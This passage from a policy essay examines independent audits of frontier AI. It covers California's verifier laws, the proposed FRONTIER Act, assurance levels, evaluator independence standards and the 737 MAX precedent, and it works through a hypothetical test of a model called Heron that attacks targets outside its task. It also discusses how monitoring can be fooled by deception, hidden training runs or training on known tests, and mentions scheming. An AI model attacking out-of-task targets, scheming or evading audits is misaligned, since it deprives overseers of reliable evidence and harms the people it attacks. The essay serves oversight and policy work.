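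The department can write rules to carry out the Act, so it could perhaps demand more detail about outside evaluations. It probably could not use this power to create an audit duty that the legislature left out. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### California's designated verifiers

California has focused on who is competent to audit. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Ramos reports that the governor's office described them as the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI. Illinois had passed its audit law two months earlier, but without a system for approving auditors.

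SB 813 creates the formal status of independent verification organisation for private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency will also write procedures for suspending verifiers for failings such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

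A public body would vouch for the evaluator's competence, which resembles the accreditation that frontier AI has lacked. The agency must make clear that it is not endorsing any model. Its standards working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help shape the rules for the people who may audit them.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework "voluntary" and says it takes effect on January 1. Verifiers must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but they do not have to name clients that did badly. A developer could therefore keep an unfavourable audit report private, unless another law or the contract required disclosure.

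Lawmakers also narrowed the law's definition of an audit. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* analysis, included audits of whether an AI system complied with state law and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers only controls, processes and systems needed to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, an audit might mainly check whether it follows its own framework, as SB 53 requires.

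The state will still select verifiers partly for their expertise in assessing risk, and SB 813 does not stop them from testing whether a model is dangerous. But a developer could advertise an audit by a state-designated verifier that had checked only the developer's compliance procedures. A customer who saw "AI safety" in the law's name might easily think the verifier had tested whether the model was dangerous.

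AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally and creates a state registry for them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analysis describes minimum standards for audits conducted under any state statute. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, a machine-generated summary of a March 2026 version, lists bans on conflicts of interest and on unauthorised disclosure of information, as well as a system for reporting auditors' misconduct. Lawmakers may have changed these provisions before the bill passed. Like SB 813, AB 1405 regulates auditors and seems to leave other laws to determine who needs an audit.

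The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, opposed AB 1405. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, supported both bills and called them complementary, because the AB 1405 registry could set a minimum standard for all AI auditors, while designation under SB 813 would identify those with proven expertise in risk.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

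The FRONTIER Act would go furthest, because it would have private verifiers judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House sent it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January.

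The bill would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor would also have access to personnel and systems. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, making it harder for a company to pass the audit by promising almost nothing.

Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a procedure with short deadlines:

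1. The verifier reports at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously. It identifies any deficiency and recommends corrections.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. The developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including the opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report.

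Sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time prevents the developer from suppressing it or withholding it while it negotiates. If new information overturns an earlier favourable assessment, the verifier must file another report within seven days.

The bill would fine a developer for refusing access or failing to submit a response, but not expressly for rejecting a recommended correction. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to specify when corrections become mandatory. Until then, a developer whose safeguards the verifier found inadequate could respond on time and decline to make any changes.

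The verifier has more influence if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which it must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary decides independently whether the danger is real, and can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The developer can challenge the order at a hearing and in court. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, the government would have to ask a judge before stopping a model.

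### What the verifier would have to decide

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to reduce a model's catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the anticipated benefits outweigh the risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A verifier therefore can't determine whether the risk is acceptable from dangerous-capability tests alone.

Suppose a model is expected to produce $80 billion in benefits over a year and has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model passes if the verifier only compares expected benefits with expected damage. If the expected benefits were $40 billion, it would fail. Many people would reject the 1 percent risk in both cases, especially if the developer's customers got most of the benefits and everyone else shared the risk.

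For the calculation, verifiers would also have to forecast what the model will do for medicine, business and science. Safety experts may know how to test a biology filter, but they are poorly placed to make that forecast. The developer would probably have the most detailed forecasts and an obvious interest in making them optimistic. A strict verifier could discount them, but the bill sets no threshold that would lead different verifiers to the same answer.

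This is still closer to a safety audit than anything in the state laws. If a framework allowed a dangerous release, a licensed verifier could call the framework inadequate, while a compliance auditor could only confirm that the company had followed it.

### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, was the source of California's SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom supports a licensed-verifier model, in which a government approves private organisations and holds them to an overall goal. The organisations choose their own tests, and developers choose which organisation to use.

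Supporters expect licensed verifiers to bring in expertise that governments struggle to hire and to let tests change faster than legislation can. The FRONTIER Act requires licence applicants to explain how they will keep their methods up to date, and the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. The Act also lets verifiers subcontract specialist work, such as a biology assessment, but they remain responsible for the result.

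The main objection is that a developer can choose the most lenient verifier. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month, and a strict verifier would probably recommend another month of work before release. The developer would gain far more by choosing a lenient verifier than by negotiating a lower price on a $5 million fee. Competition among verifiers might improve the tests, but it might also reward verifiers for missing problems.

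The threat of losing its licence discourages a verifier from being lenient if the government is likely to notice. Suppose leniency brings a verifier an extra $20 million a year and its licence is worth $300 million. If leniency adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing the licence, the expected cost is only $6 million, so leniency is profitable. If regular checks raise the added chance to 10 points, the expected cost is $30 million, which is more than the verifier gains.

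The bill would give the Under Secretary some of the powers needed for such checks. The office could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, as engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. It would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models failed to reach acceptable safety, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, though a verifier afraid of losing its licence might recommend more corrections than a model needs.

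These tools would work only if the Under Secretary used them regularly, and the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments. A government that wanted AI systems released quickly could license lenient verifiers and seldom check them. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report each year on the verifiers' capacity and independence, so Congress would have a chance to notice such a problem.

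The shortage of evaluators could weaken the system before verifiers begin to compete. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to do the work. If no organisation qualified, the requirement would never take effect. A low licensing standard would bring in verifiers sooner, but they might lack the skill to find a subtle danger or be unable to afford losing a client.

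Congress could also override the state laws before the federal system was ready. According to the sponsors' summary, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk audits. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Illinois, by contrast, lets developers comply with a federal law instead only if that law also requires comparable independent audits.

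### What legal protection an audit provides

People also disagree about whether developers should get legal protection in return for verification. An early version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI systems, and certification would have created a legal presumption that might have protected developers in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. This would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the cheapest certificate a court would accept.

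The enacted law drops that bargain. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can use the audit as evidence that it took care, but the injured person can still argue that the auditor missed the danger. Under the law, failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

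A respected verifier's report could still impress a jury, so an audit may offer some legal protection. But if a developer ignored a verifier's warning about a weakness, the warning might become some of the best evidence against the developer. Audits under SB 813 are voluntary, so a developer that expects bad findings may prefer not to order one.

The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The injured person would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard. If a model caused a $2 billion cyberattack without physically injuring anyone, the victims could not sue the verifier even if the verifier had deliberately ignored the danger.

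Some immunity is practical because a small evaluator could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might be unable to buy insurance against one. Without protection, verification might be left to a few huge companies, or verifiers might reject nearly every model. But the bill protects careless verifiers as well as unlucky ones, which makes the Under Secretary's supervision more important. A narrower rule could cap what verifiers pay while still letting people sue over gross negligence.

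### The White House accord

The voluntary alternative, the White House accord of September 29, 2026, calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could apparently keep its promise by hiring an auditor to check its procedures without testing a model, or an evaluator to test a model without checking whether the company followed its framework.

The companies can start work under the accord without waiting for regulations, and they can quickly change the arrangements if a test turns out to be poor, which matters while the methods are immature. But the accord leaves each company free to choose a sympathetic auditor and agree on a narrow scope. OpenAI's embedded evaluations plausibly meet the accord's commitments, as Mowshowitz argued, despite their limits on publication. The accord is also nonbinding, so a company that received an adverse report would not have to delay its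 model.

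## Standards for agreeing that a system has failed

The companies that signed the White House accord did not agree on what would count as a bad result. The lack of an agreed limit mattered in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, separately from its embedded team's work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

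Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, in her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range would put Anthropic over the threshold if "dramatic" meant a 20 percent increase, but would leave the question open if it meant at least a doubling. Cotra had no authority to decide, and McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

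People with opposed interests are more likely to accept a verdict if they agreed on the rules before they knew whom it would hurt. AI evaluators have drafted rules on how deep an audit should go and how independent the evaluator should be. Financial auditors and aircraft regulators have long experience with other parts of the problem.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusion. They differ from the access levels described earlier, which concern what an evaluator receives. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work if companies adopted the scheme.

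| Level | What the auditor gets and does | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Tests several versions through an API, with filters on and off; reads a few internal documents; relies heavily on company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable; early pilots complete |
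| AAL-2, moderate | Gets grey-box access, safety cases, incident records and interviews; repeats a sample of the company's tests | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Gets white-box access to all models and may examine any system or decision; monitors continuously for years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
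| AAL-4, very high | Several independent teams use tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

An AAL-1 audit would take a few weeks to a few months and cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels might cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

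They described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's November report seems to come closer to AAL-2, since METR's staff saw sensitive data and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. But the report was about the pace of research, and a full AAL-2 audit would also cover matters such as how the company decides on releases.

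Brundage and colleagues worry especially about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about the part it examined. An auditor may study the safest product while a riskier model runs inside the company, or staff may loosen a filter a week after the audit. Components that are safe on their own can become dangerous when someone connects them. A company can also protect its public interface well but leave the model's weights easy to steal.

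These errors cast more doubt on a pass than on a fail. If an auditor at AAL-1 records a working attack, the developer's best reply may be that customers use a different configuration. An auditor at AAL-2 would address that objection by checking that the model it examined is the one the company has deployed.

Audits of this kind let companies fix problems before the report comes out. That is good for safety, but it means some failures might never become public. An auditor can prevent this by publishing the original finding alongside the correction, as METR did when it reviewed both versions of Anthropic's report on automated research.

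### The conditions in AEF-1

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, concerns the terms on which an evaluator works. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. SecureBio, which helped to write the standard, describes its own practice in five areas:

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the developer will release and another without safety training or filters. It discloses what it got and reports publicly if this was not enough.
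- **Conflicts of interest.** Under section 2.2, the developer must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts, including a competitor's equity stake in it. The evaluator must also answer whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time.
- **Analytic autonomy.** SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the public report.
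- **Transparent methods and results.** It publishes the tests, tools, settings, results and period of access, in enough detail for readers to interpret the findings.
- **Sensitive information.** Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot hide bad results. SecureBio tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

None of these conditions sets a failing score. They make a finding easier to believe, which is necessary for agreement but far from enough to decide that a system has failed.

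The employment question is also easy to pass. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that an evaluator could truthfully answer no while holding a job offer from the developer, or after having left the company a month ago. One member of METR's team for the November report was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR apparently disclosed the talks there, but the checklist answer alone would have misled readers. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

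Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 covers control by the developer but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI made Goodfire one of its embedded evaluators in 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work because of it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The panels that write American cardiology guidelines follow a stricter rule. An expert with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

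A longer checklist could close both gaps. Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access is harder to answer, because a disclosure form does not change who grants that access.

### Assurance and the four audit opinions

Financial auditors use fixed wording to state how sure they are. *Reasonable assurance* is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and it lets the auditor state positively that the accounts are fair. *Limited assurance* takes less work, mostly questions and analysis, and the auditor reports only that nothing came to its attention to suggest the accounts were wrong. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1 is worded like limited assurance, because the auditor "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the system can't reliably help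 with them.

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post by the AI audit firm BABL AI, explains that ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance of matters other than financial accounts, separates five roles. These are the party responsible for the subject being checked, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the check, the practitioner who carries out the check, and the intended users who rely on the result. An AI developer often fills the first three roles.

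A financial auditor gives one of four opinions: unmodified, qualified, adverse, or a disclaimer of opinion. The international standard ISA 705 governs the last three, and each has a natural equivalent in AI safety evaluations.

| Opinion | In a financial audit | In an AI evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The evidence supports the claim that the model is below the threshold |
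| Qualified | They are fair except for a particular matter | The evidence supports the claim except in biology, which the evaluator could not test |
| Adverse | Errors are so serious and widespread that the accounts as a whole are not fair | The evidence shows that the model is over the threshold |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacked evidence on matters that could affect the accounts as a whole, so it gives no opinion | The evaluator lacked the access it needed to reach a view |

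Suppose a developer gives an evaluator one week with a model that refuses most hacking requests. The developer declines to supply a version without refusals, and the model scores 3 percent on the hacking test. Under current practice, the evaluator might report the score with a warning about limited access, and the developer might then announce that outside tests had found little danger. If the evaluator issued a disclaimer instead, it would state that it could not form an opinion on the model's hacking ability and explain why, and the developer would struggle to present that as evidence of safety.

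A disclaimer would be wrong for an evaluator that saw enough evidence to reach a view but could not publish that evidence. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, but METR had seen the redacted material and reached a view. Readers who can see only the redacted report need a second evaluator who has read the unredacted one.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 and its American counterpart as precedents, but those standards are milder. An auditor who can't get evidence normally qualifies or disclaims an opinion, or resigns, rather than concluding that the accounts are false. That seems the better rule for AI too, since a developer may withhold a model's design for reasons unrelated to the model's danger.

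In finance, an auditor's disclaimer of opinion hurts a company because others insist on a clean opinion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts with a disclaimer. Few people could refuse an AI model because its evaluator issued one, so for now a disclaimer would mainly embarrass the developer.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

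Aircraft regulators have gone further than AI companies by giving the manufacturer's staff a formal role in safety decisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises companies such as Boeing to select employees who can approve test results, designs and safety analyses on the FAA's behalf while remaining on the company's payroll. The FAA can keep any of these decisions for itself. It delegates because the manufacturer has most of the experts, which is much the same reason people give for letting AI developers judge their own models.

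Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by American and foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

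During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020) found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training said they did not.

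The FAA could not always rely on the Boeing employees to whom it had delegated authority. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the delegated employees knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the delegated employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

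Congress kept the delegation system but changed it in December 2020. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve the employees a manufacturer selects for delegated work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including later changes, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new features. Managers who interfere with delegated employees can face penalties. In 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act found that retaliation was still possible at Boeing, for example through pay. The FAA had also taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft from Boeing, and in September 2025 it returned only part of that work.

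The FAA had the legal power to examine MCAS, while no American authority has that power over a frontier model. The power did not help because the people who needed to know what had changed did not know. Rules for verdicts on AI systems would need to specify the exact version tested and require the developer to report any material change to everyone who relies on the result.

### A worked protocol

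Suppose a developer wants to release a model called Heron, which works on its own in customers' software. The developer has promised that Heron, with its normal safeguards on, will attack a target outside its task in at most 2 percent of runs on a demanding set of tasks.

1. **Rules.** Before testing, the developer, two evaluators and a three-person panel sign the rules. Each evaluator will do 600 separate runs. Heron fails if both evaluators count 19 or more attacks and passes if both count 5 or fewer. Any other result is undecided, which does not clear Heron for release. These limits come from the interval method applied earlier to AISI's runs. The rules also define an attack, explain when a run is void, and name the exact version of Heron.
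2. **Test.** The first evaluator has 20 business days and counts 27 attacks.
3. **Repetition.** A second evaluator, chosen by the panel and with different funders, has 10 business days. It repeats the test and rescores a sample of the first evaluator's transcripts without seeing the original scores. It counts 21 attacks in its own runs.
4. **Reply.** The developer has 10 business days to respond. It shows that 30 of the first evaluator's runs used a faulty prompt, which told Heron that it could not finish the task within its limits. Seven of the attacks came from those runs.
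5. **Adjudication.** The panel has 10 business days. It accepts the complaint and voids the 30 runs, which leaves 20 attacks in 570. The limit for that number of runs is 18, so Heron has still failed.
6. **Publication.** The panel publishes both results, the developer's reply and its own reasons. One member dissents on the ground that Heron had good reason to think its targets were simulated, and the panel publishes the dissent with the decision.

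The whole process takes 50 business days, or ten weeks. A developer that wanted to release a model as quickly as OpenAI released Astra would have to start much earlier. Two engagements at the price estimated for AAL-1 would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million, plus the panel's fees.

Requiring both evaluators to find a failure protects the developer from a failure caused by chance. If Heron's true rate were exactly 2 percent, it would fail a single test about 4 percent of the time, but it would fail both of two independent tests only about 0.1 percent of the time. The rule also makes it more likely that a dangerous model will not be found to have failed. A model with a true rate of 4 percent would fail one test about 88 percent of the time, but both only about 77 percent. A split result therefore can't count as a pass, and the developer would have to fix the model or pay for more runs.

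If the developer had refused to let the evaluators test Heron with its normal safeguards, the evaluators would have declined to give a verdict, and the rules would have treated the result as undecided.

| Step | Precedent | What remains a proposal for frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass mark and scoring fixed beforehand | Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance; OpenAI sets indicative thresholds but does not publish them | A published number that binds the developer |
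| Test by an outside evaluator | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and government institutes already do this | Little |
| Repetition by a second evaluator | Engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat | Routine repetition |
| Deadline for the developer's reply | Evaluators let developers check drafts; the FRONTIER Act would allow 14 days for a response | A deadline that applies without a new law |
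| Named adjudicator | British construction disputes | Nearly all of it |
| Publication of dissent | Judges and members of the US National Transportation Safety Board publish dissents | A guaranteed right to publish |

Adjudication in the British construction industry is a useful model for the panel. Since the 1990s, either side of a construction contract has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The decision binds both sides until a court, an arbitrator or an agreement settles the matter for good. A provisional decision would suit AI because a final judgment might arrive after the developer had replaced the model. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators include dispute channels, but the disputes go to people inside OpenAI.

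Someone would have to appoint and pay the panel. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation, and they suggest such organisations could arbitrate disputes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Either body could appoint the panel if its income did not depend on the verdicts. A standards body run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be a poor choice, because each company would be judging a rival or itself. If qualified people are scarce, the panel could follow the cardiologists' rule and let members with ties to a competitor give advice without voting.

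The panel would decide only whether Heron had failed. Failing would have consequences only if a law or contract imposed them, such as a contract in which the developer promised a large customer not to release a failed model.

### If the criteria age or leak

Fixed criteria can become outdated because developers improve their models within months. A test that separates safe from dangerous models in January may be useless by December. Developers can also train their next model on any test they know.

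The protocol fixes the criteria for one model at a time, so the parties could revise them between models, as long as nobody changes them after seeing a result. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their main assumptions no longer hold. If Heron had passed and the developer then gave it new tools or relaxed a filter, the pass would lapse. A failure should last until someone repeats the test, because otherwise the developer could escape it with a trivial update.

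Evaluators can publish a pass mark and scoring rule while keeping the tasks secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely to itself and compares results on them with those on the tasks it shares. If Heron attacked in 1 percent of the shared scenarios but 7 percent of equally difficult secret ones, its developer had probably trained it on the shared ones, deliberately or not. SecureBio also reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't work on particular tasks.

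Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder for the developer to challenge a bad one. The panel could inspect the tasks on the developer's behalf, and the evaluator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the task set before the test, which would expose any later change. Secret tasks also lose some of their value with each use, because the developer may learn what kind of behaviour scores well, so someone would have to keep paying for new ones.

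### Is the science ready for binding verdicts?

The other objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure these things well enough to justify binding standards. For the same reason, AISI doubts that evaluations can serve as certificates. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. Systems that act on their own or alongside other agents introduce many more sources of variation.

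The immaturity of the science is a strong argument against making a pass binding, but a finding of failure can be much narrower than a pass. The panel ruled only that one version of Heron exceeded an agreed rate on agreed tasks, and two evaluators could establish that even if nobody understood why. When the parties choose the tasks, they have to settle the separate question of how much those tasks reveal about the real world.

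Developers also make release decisions on the same immature evidence. If the evidence is too weak for an outside panel to find that a model has failed, it is probably too weak for the developer to be confident that the model has passed. The protocol would at least let an evaluator report that doubt by returning an undecided result or a disclaimer.

Government institutes have begun to agree on methods. In July 2026, their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science produced its first shared guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network's members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU. AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can check. In California, Governor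 Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Shared methods would reduce arguments about how to run a test, but people would still have to choose the pass mark. Heron's 2 percent limit is a judgement about how many attacks on strangers are tolerable, and better measurement can't determine that number.

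The objection still largely holds for claims about what a model wants or would do in situations nobody can test. A binding rule could start with specific acts that evaluators can observe and repeat, such as breaking into a hardened browser or attacking a target outside the assigned task. For scheming and other hidden aims, evaluators could publish findings and dissents without a binding verdict until their tests become more reliable.
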